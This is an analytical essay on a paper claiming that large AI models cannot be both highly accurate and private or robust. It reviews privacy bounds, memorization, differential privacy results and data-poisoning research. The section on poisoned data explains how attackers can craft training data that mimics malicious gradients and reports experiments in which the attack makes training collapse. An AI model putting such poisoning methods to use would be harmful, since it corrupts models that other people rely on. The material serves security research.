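# El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors on the "impossible security" of very large foundation models

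## The paper and what it claims

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), argues that a very large model trained on data from many different people cannot be highly accurate and also keep their data private. It argues separately that such a model cannot be highly accurate and also withstand people who deliberately feed it misleading data. The first version went online on 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, as *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models*. A revised version with the present title followed on 9 May 2023.

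The 2022 version has seven authors. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi listed École Polytechnique, near Paris, as his affiliation; Polytechnique Insights' profile *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* also lists him as a research scientist at Google. Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta, Rafael Pinot and John Stephan worked at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Lê Nguyên Hoang, an AI security researcher who also runs a popular science channel on YouTube, listed Tournesol, a non-profit association that he co-founded and presides over, according to Polytechnique Insights. The paper is a preprint, and Pinot's page *Outreach Activities* lists it under technical reports.

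"SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security paper that organizes known results and draws a conclusion from them. The results here are mostly lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can push an error below a certain size. The privacy bound comes from other researchers, and the poisoning bound comes from earlier work by several of the same authors. The new part is the argument that these bounds, together with some facts about how companies train large models, make a case against the models themselves.

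### Models, gradients and averages

In this literature, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text and uses its parameters to compute a probability for every word that could come next. The number of parameters is the model's dimension, d. To train the model, a program runs it on examples (the training data), measures the error in its predictions, and computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter. The program uses the gradient to adjust each parameter so that the error shrinks, and repeats the process many times. A foundation model is a large model trained this way on broad data, which developers then adapt to many tasks. In the 2023 version, the authors use the term "large AI model" instead.

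When the data come from many users, each user's data yield a vector of this kind, and the program averages the vectors. Computing this average is called mean estimation, and most of the paper's mathematics is about it.

A simple example shows why protecting users' data makes a model less accurate. Suppose a model has one parameter and four users, whose data would change the parameter by 0, 1, 2 and 5. The average change is 2. Publishing that average would let anyone who knows the first three numbers work out the fourth. Adding random noise to the average would hide the fourth number but also make the average less accurate.

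Suppose the fourth user is a poisoner, someone who supplies arbitrary and possibly malicious data, and sends 97 instead of 5. The average jumps to 25. A program could discard extreme values, but it would then also discard an honest 5 from someone whose writing is unusual. If all the honest users had sent the same number, neither protection would have made the average much less accurate. The problem comes from heterogeneity, the degree to which users' data, and the vectors computed from them, differ.

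The authors want both privacy for users and robustness, meaning resistance to poisoners. They use "security" to mean only robustness in the 2022 abstract, where it appears beside "privacy", but to mean both in the 2023 abstract.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. High accuracy takes more text than vetted sources can supply. Developers therefore turn to what ordinary users write, which includes private matters and the output of fake accounts.
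2. High accuracy also takes a very large number of parameters, and models of that size do best when they fit their training data exactly. The authors equate this with memorizing the data.
3. Users differ greatly in what they write, and no single user writes enough to give a full picture of their own habits. The vectors computed from their data differ greatly as well.
4. Training consists largely of averaging such vectors, over and over.
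5. Any method of averaging that guarantees privacy has an error that nobody can remove, and so does any method that must cope with poisoners. The error grows with the length that users' vectors can have, which the authors expect to rise with the number of parameters.
6. A developer who wants the highest accuracy must therefore give up on privacy and on robustness, and a developer who wants either one must accept a less accurate model.

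The authors prove only that protected averaging has an unavoidable error. Their points about data, size and users are hedged observations about the models of 2022 and 2023. For example, they write that accuracy "seems to require" memorization. The difficulty of averaging also need not carry over in full to training, as the authors partly concede in a footnote to the 2022 version. They write that particular models may escape the impossibility, for instance by learning nothing, but that they see no clear reason why transformers, the design behind today's language models, would be a drastic exception. They may be right, but the absence of a known reason is weaker support than a proof.

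### How much is impossible

The title makes the broadest claim, which can be true only if it is limited to accurate models. Taken alone, "impossible safety" would mean that nobody can build a safe large model of any kind. This is false, because a program can ignore its training data and set every parameter at random. The resulting model is useless, but it leaks nothing about anyone and cannot be poisoned.

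In the 2023 abstract, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and their coauthors deny that anyone can build "arbitrarily accurate and secure" models. "Arbitrarily accurate" means that for any error above zero, however small, some method gets below it. They are therefore claiming that security keeps the error above some minimum, which could be high enough to ruin the model or too low for a user to notice. They plainly believe it is high. In the 2022 version, they state the paper's main claim as "security demands a drastic reduction of performance". Both abstracts refer to a "compelling case" against combining high accuracy with security, but neither gives a number for "high".

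The theorems prove less than either. For any private method of averaging, the expected error is large on at least one set of user vectors. For any averaging method, private or not, there is a set of vectors and a choice of honest users for which poisoners do at least a certain amount of damage. These results concern the worst case, and they apply to averages of vectors rather than to chatbots. Much of the argument depends on a separate question, which is how closely real users' data resemble the worst case.

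El-Mhamdi also gives a looser summary in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, where he describes the paper as showing that foundation models cannot be large, robust and privacy-preserving. This summary again omits accuracy. The paper treats robustness and privacy in separate theorems, and the authors conclude that a large and highly accurate model fails on each. That is a stronger claim than the summary, which could suggest that a large model might achieve either one alone. The authors prove nothing about any added difficulty of achieving both together.

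### What the authors ask for

Both versions end with demands, which is where they differ most. In 2022 the authors asked regulators for much tighter restrictions on high-stakes algorithms and for money to test and audit them before large-scale deployment, as regulators do with drugs and vaccines. In 2023 they turned this into a legal principle, a "presumption of non-compliance". Authorities would assume that a large model breaks the law, for instance the European Union's data protection regulation or rules against discrimination, until its developer showed otherwise. Developers would need a certificate from a well-funded, independent agency before selling the model. The authors argue for this because civil society lacks the money, time, expertise and data to prove violations from outside, while companies publish less and less about how they build their models.

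They support the proposal with their impossibility theorems and the many problems that researchers have already found in large models. The theorems add little support, since a worst-case bound on averages cannot show that any given model breaks a privacy law. But the proposal is justified without them, because the harm is plausible and the developer holds the evidence. Aircraft makers and drug companies are already treated on roughly the same basis.

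In both versions, the authors argue that scientists should be stricter with positive claims of safety and privacy, and should give more weight to security research when they review papers, invite speakers, hire, promote and award grants. In 2023 the authors also addressed journalists, and asked both groups to look harder at conflicts of interest in AI research, citing the tobacco, sugar and oil industries as a warning.

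In 2022, the authors demanded that developers observe a moratorium on the large-scale development, deployment and commercialization of foundation models, but the 2023 version drops "development". This weakens the demand considerably, because a laboratory could comply with the later version and still train ever larger models, provided it did not release them. The moratorium is nevertheless wider than the paper's title suggests. It covers any high-dimensional model that learns mostly from varied user data, and the authors have the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook in mind as much as chatbots. They first called for the moratorium, which has no end date, about half a year before more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in AI development. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's repost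 of an April 2023 New York Times article, mentions the letter.

In the 2023 version, the authors also call for three lines of research, including correlated differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy guarantees that removing one person's data barely changes what a training program is likely to produce, but facts about that person may also appear in other people's data, as when parents discuss a child's illness by email. The correlated form is meant to protect those facts too.

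Another is certifying those who supply data, ideally with "proof of personhood", a digital identifier limited to one per person, so that one attacker cannot pose as thousands of users. The authors also want ways to certify a supplier's expertise.

The last proposal is to build large, secure and public datasets of human judgments about how influential AI systems should behave. Their usual example is Tournesol. Hoang presides over it and El-Mhamdi coauthored its founding paper, so they have an interest in the recommendation, although the paper lists Hoang's affiliation on its first page. None of these proposals would refute the theorems. Certification would reduce the number of poisoners. Carefully vetted data would reduce the reliance on unknown users, but the authors expect that using only such data would lower performance, since there is far less of it.

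### Google and the first version

A footnote in both versions states that Google's approval system had "long" stalled the paper because one author was also affiliated with the company. That author was El-Mhamdi, and two newspaper accounts from April 2023 give more details.

According to the New York Times account in Communications Today, Google refused in January 2022 to let El-Mhamdi publish the paper, and its reviewers asked for substantial changes. He declined to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned in early 2023, partly because of what he called "research censorship". According to the Bloomberg account in Insurance Journal, Google questioned his participation in the research under its name, and he offered to drop the Google affiliation rather than go through the process of defending his work. He says he left in February 2023 because Google was unwilling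 to face ethical questions about AI.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A company can ask for changes and also object to the use of its name, and eight months between refusal and release could reasonably be called "long". One account emphasises a prohibition, while the other emphasises a voluntary step. El-Mhamdi is the only participant either article names on the matter. Neither article quotes Google on the paper, though a spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told both newspapers in general terms that responsible AI remained a top priority. El-Mhamdi stayed in academic research, and École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026) describes him as a professor there.

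Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland who writes about technology, praised the 2022 version, *SoK*, in an April 2023 note after what he called a quick read. In May, he wrote in a note on the revised version, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, that its writers, "working for Google at the time", had "apparently" been forced to tone the first version down. He repeated the idea in his newsletter, *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, saying that the update finally contained what the writers had wanted to say all along.

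Bjarnason gives no source for this claim, and the evidence is mostly against it. El-Mhamdi's six coauthors on the 2022 version list no post at Google, and El-Mhamdi himself refused the changes, according to the New York Times. The supposedly softened text already accuses large technology companies of skewing their researchers' publications and compares the practice to the tobacco industry's disinformation campaigns. It is hard to imagine a Google review producing such a text.

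The revision strengthened some claims and demands and weakened others. The abstract had said the results "suggest incompatibility" and now asserts a "fundamental impossibility", and the demand on regulators became firmer. But a section that had called differential privacy "flawed" now calls the standard form "not sufficient", the belief that federated learning (training on users' own devices) protects privacy is now called a "misconception" instead of "misinformation", and the proposed moratorium shrank.

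## The premises about data, model size and averaging

The theorems about averages apply to language models only if the authors' premises about data, model size, users and training hold. Of these premises, the claim that the best models memorize their training data has held up least well.

### Text from ordinary users

El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the claim that developers need user data with a rough calculation. The English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words. The world's 100 million or so books, at about 100,000 words each, contain about 10^13 words, but many of the books are outdated, bigoted or wrong. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about 10^15 words in a decade, a hundred times as much as all the books. (The paper's figure of a million times as much as Wikipedia should be about 250,000 times, which doesn't affect the argument.) El-Mhamdi and colleagues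 also cite PaLM, a Google language model whose training data was 50% social media conversations, 27% webpages, 13% books and only 4% Wikipedia.

The calculation shows that users write far more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that developers need all of that text. *Apertus*, a pair of models from 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 1% of the users' 10^15 words, and about as much as all the books combined. The shortage is therefore of text that developers can obtain and trust.

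Later projects tested the premise more directly by leaving out most of the web. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, patents, court decisions and old books. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The table compares the better Comma model with Llama 2, a model of the same size trained on unlicensed text, and with the more recent Qwen3.

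| Model | Training tokens | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 71.3 |

Comma performs about as well as Llama 2 overall but much worse on everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their collection has too little about hobbies and sports and too few personal blogs. This supports El-Mhamdi and his coauthors, since ordinary users write this kind of text. Qwen3 performs far better than both, but it trained on 18 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of text or the amount explains the gap. The amount is also a problem, because Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

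An open licence also sets who may copy a text, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it. Comma's main training mixture is the best-known alternative to user data, yet about 20% of it comes from question-and-answer sites, programmers' discussions on GitHub and chat logs. Including wikis brings the share of user data to 30%, and a broad count that also includes webpages and shared code brings it to 52%.

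The successors do not change this much. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on Common Pile text. It scores higher than other open models of its size but lower than the models that the paper classes as legally "risky". *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that rival or surpass comparable models on multilingual tests. Their developers respected website owners' opt-outs and filtered out personal information, but the training data is still openly available web text, much of it written by ordinary people.

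Synthetic text, which other models generate, seems to be only a partial substitute for users' text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained otherwise identical models on nine datasets. One of these, MixtureVitae, combines permissively licensed text with a large amount of synthetic text. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on MixtureVitae scored close, on average, to the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded selection of educational webpages. Almost all of MixtureVitae's gains in catching up came from two of the 11 tests, which reward training on instructions and reasoning problems. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. The models that write synthetic text have also usually trained on the web themselves, so training on their output still uses the users' text indirectly.

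A weaker form of the premise still holds. All of these projects used some user text, and models trained on the narrower collections lost some accuracy. The loss looks modest for small models, but these experiments cannot measure it for the largest ones.

### Size and memorization

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors use the term "interpolation" for fitting the training data exactly. To support the claim that accuracy requires it, they cite Vitaly Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which concerns rare cases. Suppose a training set has a million examples and 200,000 of them are the only one of their kind. Each of these kinds might make up about a millionth of all future cases. No learning method can tell from a single example whether it is a useful rare case or a mistake, so the best policy is to memorize all 200,000. A method that ignores them risks failing on up to a fifth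 of future cases.

This is a good argument for memorizing rare examples, but it doesn't apply to common ones, because a model can learn their pattern and discard the details.

Language models also have too few parameters to memorize all their training data. Exact fitting is easiest when a model has more parameters than training examples, and language models usually have fewer parameters than training tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3 8B has about 4,500.

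Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured models' storage capacity directly. They count a text as memorized to the extent that the trained model can compress it further than a reference model that captures only general patterns of language. To find the maximum, they trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so everything a model retained was memorization. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data the researchers added. On real text, memorization of individual passages fell once the data exceeded this capacity, and the models began to learn general patterns instead.

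Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of that. Their largest test model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, and other measurements differ:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar experiment.
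- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model.
- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits.

The disagreement hardly matters here, because the 8-billion-parameter model occupies only about 32 gigabytes. Even if every bit of it stored training text, it could hold less than half a percent of the uncompressed data. Compression would raise that share, but the model would still fall far short of holding the full dataset.

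The best reply in the paper's defense is that a model can endanger privacy without memorizing everything. A few gigabytes can hold hundreds of millions of words, and by Feldman's argument the rare passages, which are often the most personal, are the ones worth keeping. Researchers have extracted private text from language models. But accuracy does not seem to require word-for-word recall. The developers of *Apertus* trained it with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the model never learns whole passages. They report that this strongly suppressed verbatim recall while preserving performance on other tasks. A model might still remember a fact about someone in different words, so this removes only part of the danger.

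The privacy theorem depends on the number of parameters, not on interpolation, so the mathematics requires less than the authors claim. Their evidence about the number of parameters is also mixed. The 2023 version gives Persia, with over 100 trillion parameters, as the largest reported model. But Persia is a system for training recommenders, which suggest products or videos, and nearly all of those parameters are in lookup tables for individual users and items. It supports the authors' wider claim about recommendation systems, but it is a poor guide to the size of language models.

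They also borrow an argument from Alan Turing. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, so if human-level conversation takes even 1% of them, a model needs 10^13 parameters. Qwen3 8B answers 77% of the exam questions in the table with less than a thousandth of that number. Exams don't test conversation, but the result casts doubt on using the brain to estimate how many parameters a model needs. A better reason to expect large numbers of parameters is that larger models have generally been more accurate, and the theorems are still relevant to models with billions of them.

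### Disagreement and sampling noise

The third premise is that users differ. Readers can often identify the author of a message from its style alone, and people finish the same sentence in different ways. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of "the greatest of all time tennis player is", which some users would complete with Roger Federer and others with Rafael Nadal or Novak Djokovic. They call this fundamental heterogeneity because these differences would remain even if every user supplied unlimited data.

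Empirical heterogeneity, by contrast, is sampling noise. Two people with identical habits still write different things in any given week, so the gradients computed from their texts differ. The effect is large when a model has many parameters. If each entry of the gradient varies by about σ from one word to the next, averaging over m words leaves an error of about σ/√m in each entry. For a model with d parameters, the whole error vector has length about σ√(d/m). Someone who writes 300 words a day produces about a million words in a decade. With a trillion parameters, averaging over those words leaves an error of about σ/1000 in each entry, but about 1000σ in the whole vector. Rare phrases add to the error because a small sample either misses them or gives them too much weight.

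Most of this noise cancels when a program averages over many users. It still makes protection harder, because a method that hides or limits each user's contribution has to handle the long individual vectors before they cancel. More data from each user would shorten these vectors, but it would not resolve disagreements between users, such as an argument about tennis.

Without either kind of difference, both protections would sacrifice little accuracy. If four honest users all send 2 and a poisoner sends 97, the median, or middle value, is still 2, and removing one honest user doesn't change it. The authors cite proofs that robust training is possible under roughly these conditions, provided that most users are honest and each supplies enough independent data from the same source. They are right that real users do not meet these conditions.

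A language model produces probabilities instead of a single answer, so El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors do not show that it must average its users' opinions. If 40% of writers finish the tennis sentence with Federer, 35% with Nadal and 25% with Djokovic, the most accurate single forecast is those same percentages. Fans of all three can accept it as a description of what people write. If the sentence follows a page of praise for Nadal, the model can raise Nadal's probability. Much of the apparently irreconcilable disagreement between users is a difference in context.

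Context does not remove the problem. The 40% is an average over users, so fake accounts can move it. Even when the model has reached the right percentages, a Federer fan's data still push its parameters towards Federer, and the pushes cancel only when summed over all users. A model that distinguishes people by context may also have learned who holds which opinion, which El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors consider a privacy danger in itself. And a chatbot that has to name one player, or a recommender that has to put one video first, still has to favour some users over others.

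But if fake accounts make up 1% of the writers in this example and everybody writes the sentence once, no probability moves by more than one percentage point. The danger is greater in rare contexts, where few honest people write anything and a handful of accounts can supply most of the text.

### Training as averaging

The last premise connects averages to training. Let θ be the vector of all the model's parameters and L_n(θ) the error on user n's data. Training looks for the θ that makes the total error small:

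Loss(θ) = L_1(θ) + … + L_N(θ) + R(θ),

where R is a term that discourages extreme parameters. Write ∇ for the gradient and define g_n = N∇L_n + ∇R for each user. Then

∇Loss = (g_1 + … + g_N)/N,

so every step of training follows an average of the users' vectors. If a poisoner distorts the average, or a privacy method adds noise to it, the step goes wrong as well.

A second argument treats averaging as a learning problem. Suppose that user n's error is the squared distance ‖θ − x_n‖² between the parameters θ and some vector x_n. The total error is smallest where its gradient, the sum of 2(θ − x_n), equals zero, which happens when θ is the mean of the x_n. With four users at 0, 1, 2 and 5, the total error is 14 at the mean, which is 2, and 18 at either 1 or 3. Any method that could solve every learning problem privately or robustly could therefore average privately or robustly. Since perfect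 averaging is impossible under either requirement, so is a perfect method for every learning problem.

This argument is valid, but it shows only that at least one learning problem is hard, and language modelling could be one of the easier ones. The 2022 footnote about models that may escape is missing from the matching passage of the 2023 version. For poisoning, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and their coauthors also have earlier work, in which several of them proved that robust averaging is equivalent to robust learning from differing users. That result is also about learning "in its general form". For privacy, they cite no such equivalence and write only that the difficulty of private averaging is "evidence" of a difficulty in learning.

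Another problem with the squared-distance example is that any error in the parameters is automatically an error in the result, which need not be true in a neural network. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, can change the list of parameters considerably without changing any prediction. A large error in θ may therefore do no harm, and later training steps may correct an error made in an earlier one. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and coauthors could fairly answer that an attacker will choose the errors that do matter and repeat them at every step. That answer applies less well to the random noise that protects privacy, because nobody chooses it to do damage. In both cases, the loss of accuracy has to be measured, because a bound on the parameters cannot determine it.

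### Poisoned data and poisoned gradients

Another difficulty is that the poisoning theorem assumes attackers can send any vector up to a certain length. Someone who posts text online supplies only the text, and the developer computes the gradient from it. It is not obvious that every harmful gradient can be produced this way.

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that false data can have approximately the same effect as false gradients in systems that learn a personal model for each user and a shared model that ties the personal ones together. Three of these four researchers also worked on the impossibility paper. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge over time, the attacker can also bring it as close as desired to that target with false data alone.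 The attacker works out which personal model would produce the required gradient, then supplies enough examples, labelled according to that model, for the system to learn it.

The proof requires that each user's error be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and that the system recover any user's preferred model from enough of that user's data. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression meet the second condition. In linear regression, a single false data point is enough for the attack, but with many users it has to be so extreme that a basic filter could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the same effect over many ordinary-looking points. The number of points needed grows with the square of the number of users.

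Deep neural networks generally fail the recovery condition, as the authors say. Since different parameters can produce the same predictions, it is unclear what a user's "preferred" parameters would be. The theory still applies when a developer trains only a network's last layer, but such training is a small part of building a language model.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) later tried to go further by experiment in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They computed a harmful gradient, then searched for images that would produce something close to it. They tested this on small networks that classify tiny pictures into ten categories. With plain gradient descent, poisoning 1% of the images in each step made training collapse in three of four runs. With 5%, the attack also got past a filter designed to discard suspicious gradients.

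The attack failed to ruin the same network when Bouaziz and colleagues used Adam, a common training method that rescales the gradients. Even with 20% poisoned images, the network's best accuracy fell only from about 67% to between 61% and 63%, though it took longer to get there. Sending false gradients directly reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing, with only 1% poison. Poisoned images may do less damage partly because each image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so the attacker cannot produce every gradient by altering images. Image transformers were also vulnerable, but the attack needed more poison and succeeded less often.

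Their attacker also knew the network's current parameters and could make new poison at every step. People who plant text on the web have to write it in advance, usually without knowing the parameters or when a developer will use it. They may still do serious damage, especially if they want to change a few answers rather than wreck the whole model. But the theorem assumes a stronger attacker, and neither the proof nor the experiment shows how much stronger.

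## Why private training is said to cost accuracy

The amount of noise a program must add to protect its users depends on how strong the protection has to be. Differential privacy, the standard most researchers use, measures that strength by limiting how much one person's data may change the likely results.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one user, and M a training program that makes some random choices. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set X of possible outputs,

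P[M(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ X] + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails, so it has to be tiny.

Suppose a model trained without Anna's emails has a 1% chance of producing a certain sentence about her. Leaving δ aside, training on her emails can raise this chance to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, to 7.4% if ε is 2, and to 20% if ε is 3. If ε is 5, the calculated limit is 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

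The guarantee also depends on which data the comparison removes. Under user-level privacy, which the paper's theorem concerns, it removes everything a person wrote. Under record-level privacy, it removes a single record, such as a sentence, which protects people much less if they repeat themselves. Steinke and Ullman note in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) that removing k records can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε) and also increases δ.

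El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of someone who repeats a secret in five records under record-level privacy with ε = 3. The maximum factor by which the secret can change the probability of any output rises from about 20 to e^15, which is over 3 million. Better accounting gives a smaller factor, but they say the guarantee still degrades quickly. It no longer rules out the model revealing the secret, though the model won't necessarily do so.

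### Theorem 1 in numbers

The paper's Theorem 1 comes from Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*. Suppose that each of N users has a vector with d entries and a length of at most Δ. For any private method of averaging these vectors, there is some input on which the expected squared error is at least

constant × σ(ε, δ) · d · Δ² / (N² · (log 2d)^4),

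where σ(ε, δ) is a privacy factor that grows as ε or δ shrinks.

One user can move the average by about Δ/N. To hide that movement whatever its direction, the program has to add noise of about that size to each of the d entries. The squares of these errors add up to about dΔ²/N², which is the main part of this formula.

In Kattis and Nikolov, the privacy factor is σ(ε, δ) = (0.5√ε + √(2 log(1/δ)))/ε, and its square appears in the squared error. They also require ε to be below a constant and δ to be well below 1/N. El-Mhamdi and his coauthors omit these conditions, but some limit on δ is necessary, since δ = 1 would let a program publish the exact average.

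El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d, as a vector's length does when its entries are similar in size. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound is then d²/N². They conclude that accuracy requires far fewer parameters than users (d ≪ N). Under this condition, a model with a trillion parameters would need many more users than there are people.

Take that model, with d = 10^12 and Δ = √d = 10^6, and give it a billion users. With the constant and the privacy factor set to 1,

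d · Δ² / N² = 10^12 · 10^12 / 10^18 = 10^6.

With the logarithm included, the formula as printed gives only about 1.6, because the natural logarithm of 2d is about 28.3 and its fourth power is about 640,000.

A tighter bound restores the larger number. Steinke and Ullman consider vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, which have a length of exactly √d. To get the entries of the average right to within α, on average, a private method needs

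N ≥ constant × √(d · log(1/δ)) / (α · ε).

Solving for α gives a squared error of at least a constant times d² log(1/δ)/(N²ε²), with no logarithm of d. Kattis and Nikolov derive the same bound for all vectors up to a given length, and need the logarithm only for more general sets. El-Mhamdi and his coauthors therefore understated their case, and 10^6 is the better figure.

The standard method, which adds normally distributed noise to every entry, comes close to this limit. With ε = 2 and δ = 10^−10, its expected squared error in the same example is about 1.4 × 10^7.

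### How large the error is

A squared error of 10^6 corresponds to an error vector of length 1,000, which is 0.1% of the longest possible user vector's length of 10^6. Each entry is about 1, with an error of about 0.001.

More generally, the error's length divided by Δ is √d/N. By this measure, N only needs to exceed √d, which is one million here, so a billion users are more than enough. The condition d ≪ N follows only if the error of the whole vector must be smaller than one typical entry. Neither version of the paper makes this comparison, but it is consistent with Steinke and Ullman's formula, in which the number of users required for a fixed α grows with √d.

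El-Mhamdi and colleagues already give the best reply in the 2022 version, though they use it to make a more general point. They observe that near the end of training, the average gradient can be small while each user's gradient is still large. An error of 0.1% of Δ could then be larger than the average itself.

Suppose, for example, that the entries of the users' vectors are independent random numbers of about size 1, centred on zero. The average over a billion users then has length √(d/N), or about 32, and noise of length 1,000 is about 30 times as long. The noise is shorter than the average only if N exceeds d, which is close to the paper's condition. But these users have nothing in common, so their average contains nothing worth learning. If they shared a component with 1% of the maximum length, the average would be about 10,000 long, ten times as long as the noise.

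The required number of users is therefore √d divided by the average's share of Δ. This number is far below d when users' gradients mostly point the same way, and it rises as training removes the errors that make them do so. This makes the paper's conclusion more plausible for the last improvements in accuracy than for accuracy in general.

### Gradients in few directions

The length of the noise may also be a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier findings that the noise tends to be much longer than the gradient in large models. Yet developers had lost little accuracy when they privately fine-tuned large models (trained finished models further on a small dataset).

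Li and colleagues' explanation is that gradients may lie mostly in a few directions. Noise in the other directions changes the parameters but hardly changes the model's error. For convex problems, the usual worst-case error that privacy adds grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. Li and colleagues replace √d with √k, plus a term for the part of the gradient outside the k most important directions. If that part shrinks faster than 1/√k as k grows, the added error no longer depends on d. With a trillion parameters and 10,000 important directions, √k is 100 while √d is a million.

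They also measured gradients while fine-tuning language models and found that a few directions did account for most of them. *Privately Learning Subspaces*, a 2021 paper, cites similar findings from deep learning in general and offers private ways to find the important directions, so that a program can ignore the rest.

This is a serious objection to the step from averaging to training, because Theorem 1 counts errors in every direction equally, while a model's predictions depend on some directions more than others. But the proof behind the objection assumes a convex problem and parameters that can take any value, and the number of training steps in it still grows with d. The measurements come from fine-tuning models already trained on the language, and training from scratch may involve many more directions.

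### Privacy claims that the authors reject

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and their coauthors also argue that several well-known successes in private learning protect less than they seem to. One is federated learning, in which users' devices send the developer gradients instead of text. They object that it aims for the same performance as ordinary training, and that a model which memorizes all its data cannot be private, however well the developer hides the gradients. Full memorization is a doubtful premise, but the objection holds without it, because if federated training produces much the same model as ordinary training, that model can reveal much the same secrets.

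Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. In *VaultGemma*, Google researchers Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn that it does not erase personal information the original model may already have memorized, and that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

Some companies also choose a large ε. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite ε = 14 in Apple's iOS 10, which allows a probability to change by a factor of 1.2 million. They are right that such a large ε guarantees very little, but it may still have practical value. McKenna, Huang and colleagues write in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to find out whether a person's data were in the training set. They add that still larger values have worked against attackers who try to reconstruct the data, a harder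 task.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* reported an early success that did protect whole users. Its model had 1.35 million parameters and was trained on data from 763,430 users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the model had hardly more parameters than there were users, and that the users, all Reddit commenters, were relatively alike. Both points are fair, but they show only that this model was an easy case.

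### Models trained with differential privacy

Better evidence on training a language model privately from the start has been available since 2025. McKenna and colleagues at Google trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to estimate the best model for a given amount of data, computation and privacy. With data from 100 million people and 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for the best model trained without privacy.

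With the same data and ε = 1, the benefit of more computation levels off at about 10^20 operations and 114 million parameters. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, a developer could need data from a billion people, even with a generous ε of about 10. These are estimates for current methods, not proven minimums, but they support the authors' view that privacy favours smaller models.

Google then used this research to build VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. The table gives the three models' scores, in percent, on four of the tests.

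| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | no score |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss is large, especially on trivia, where a model has to recall particular facts. Private training may not explain all of the loss, since Gemma 3 is also a newer design.

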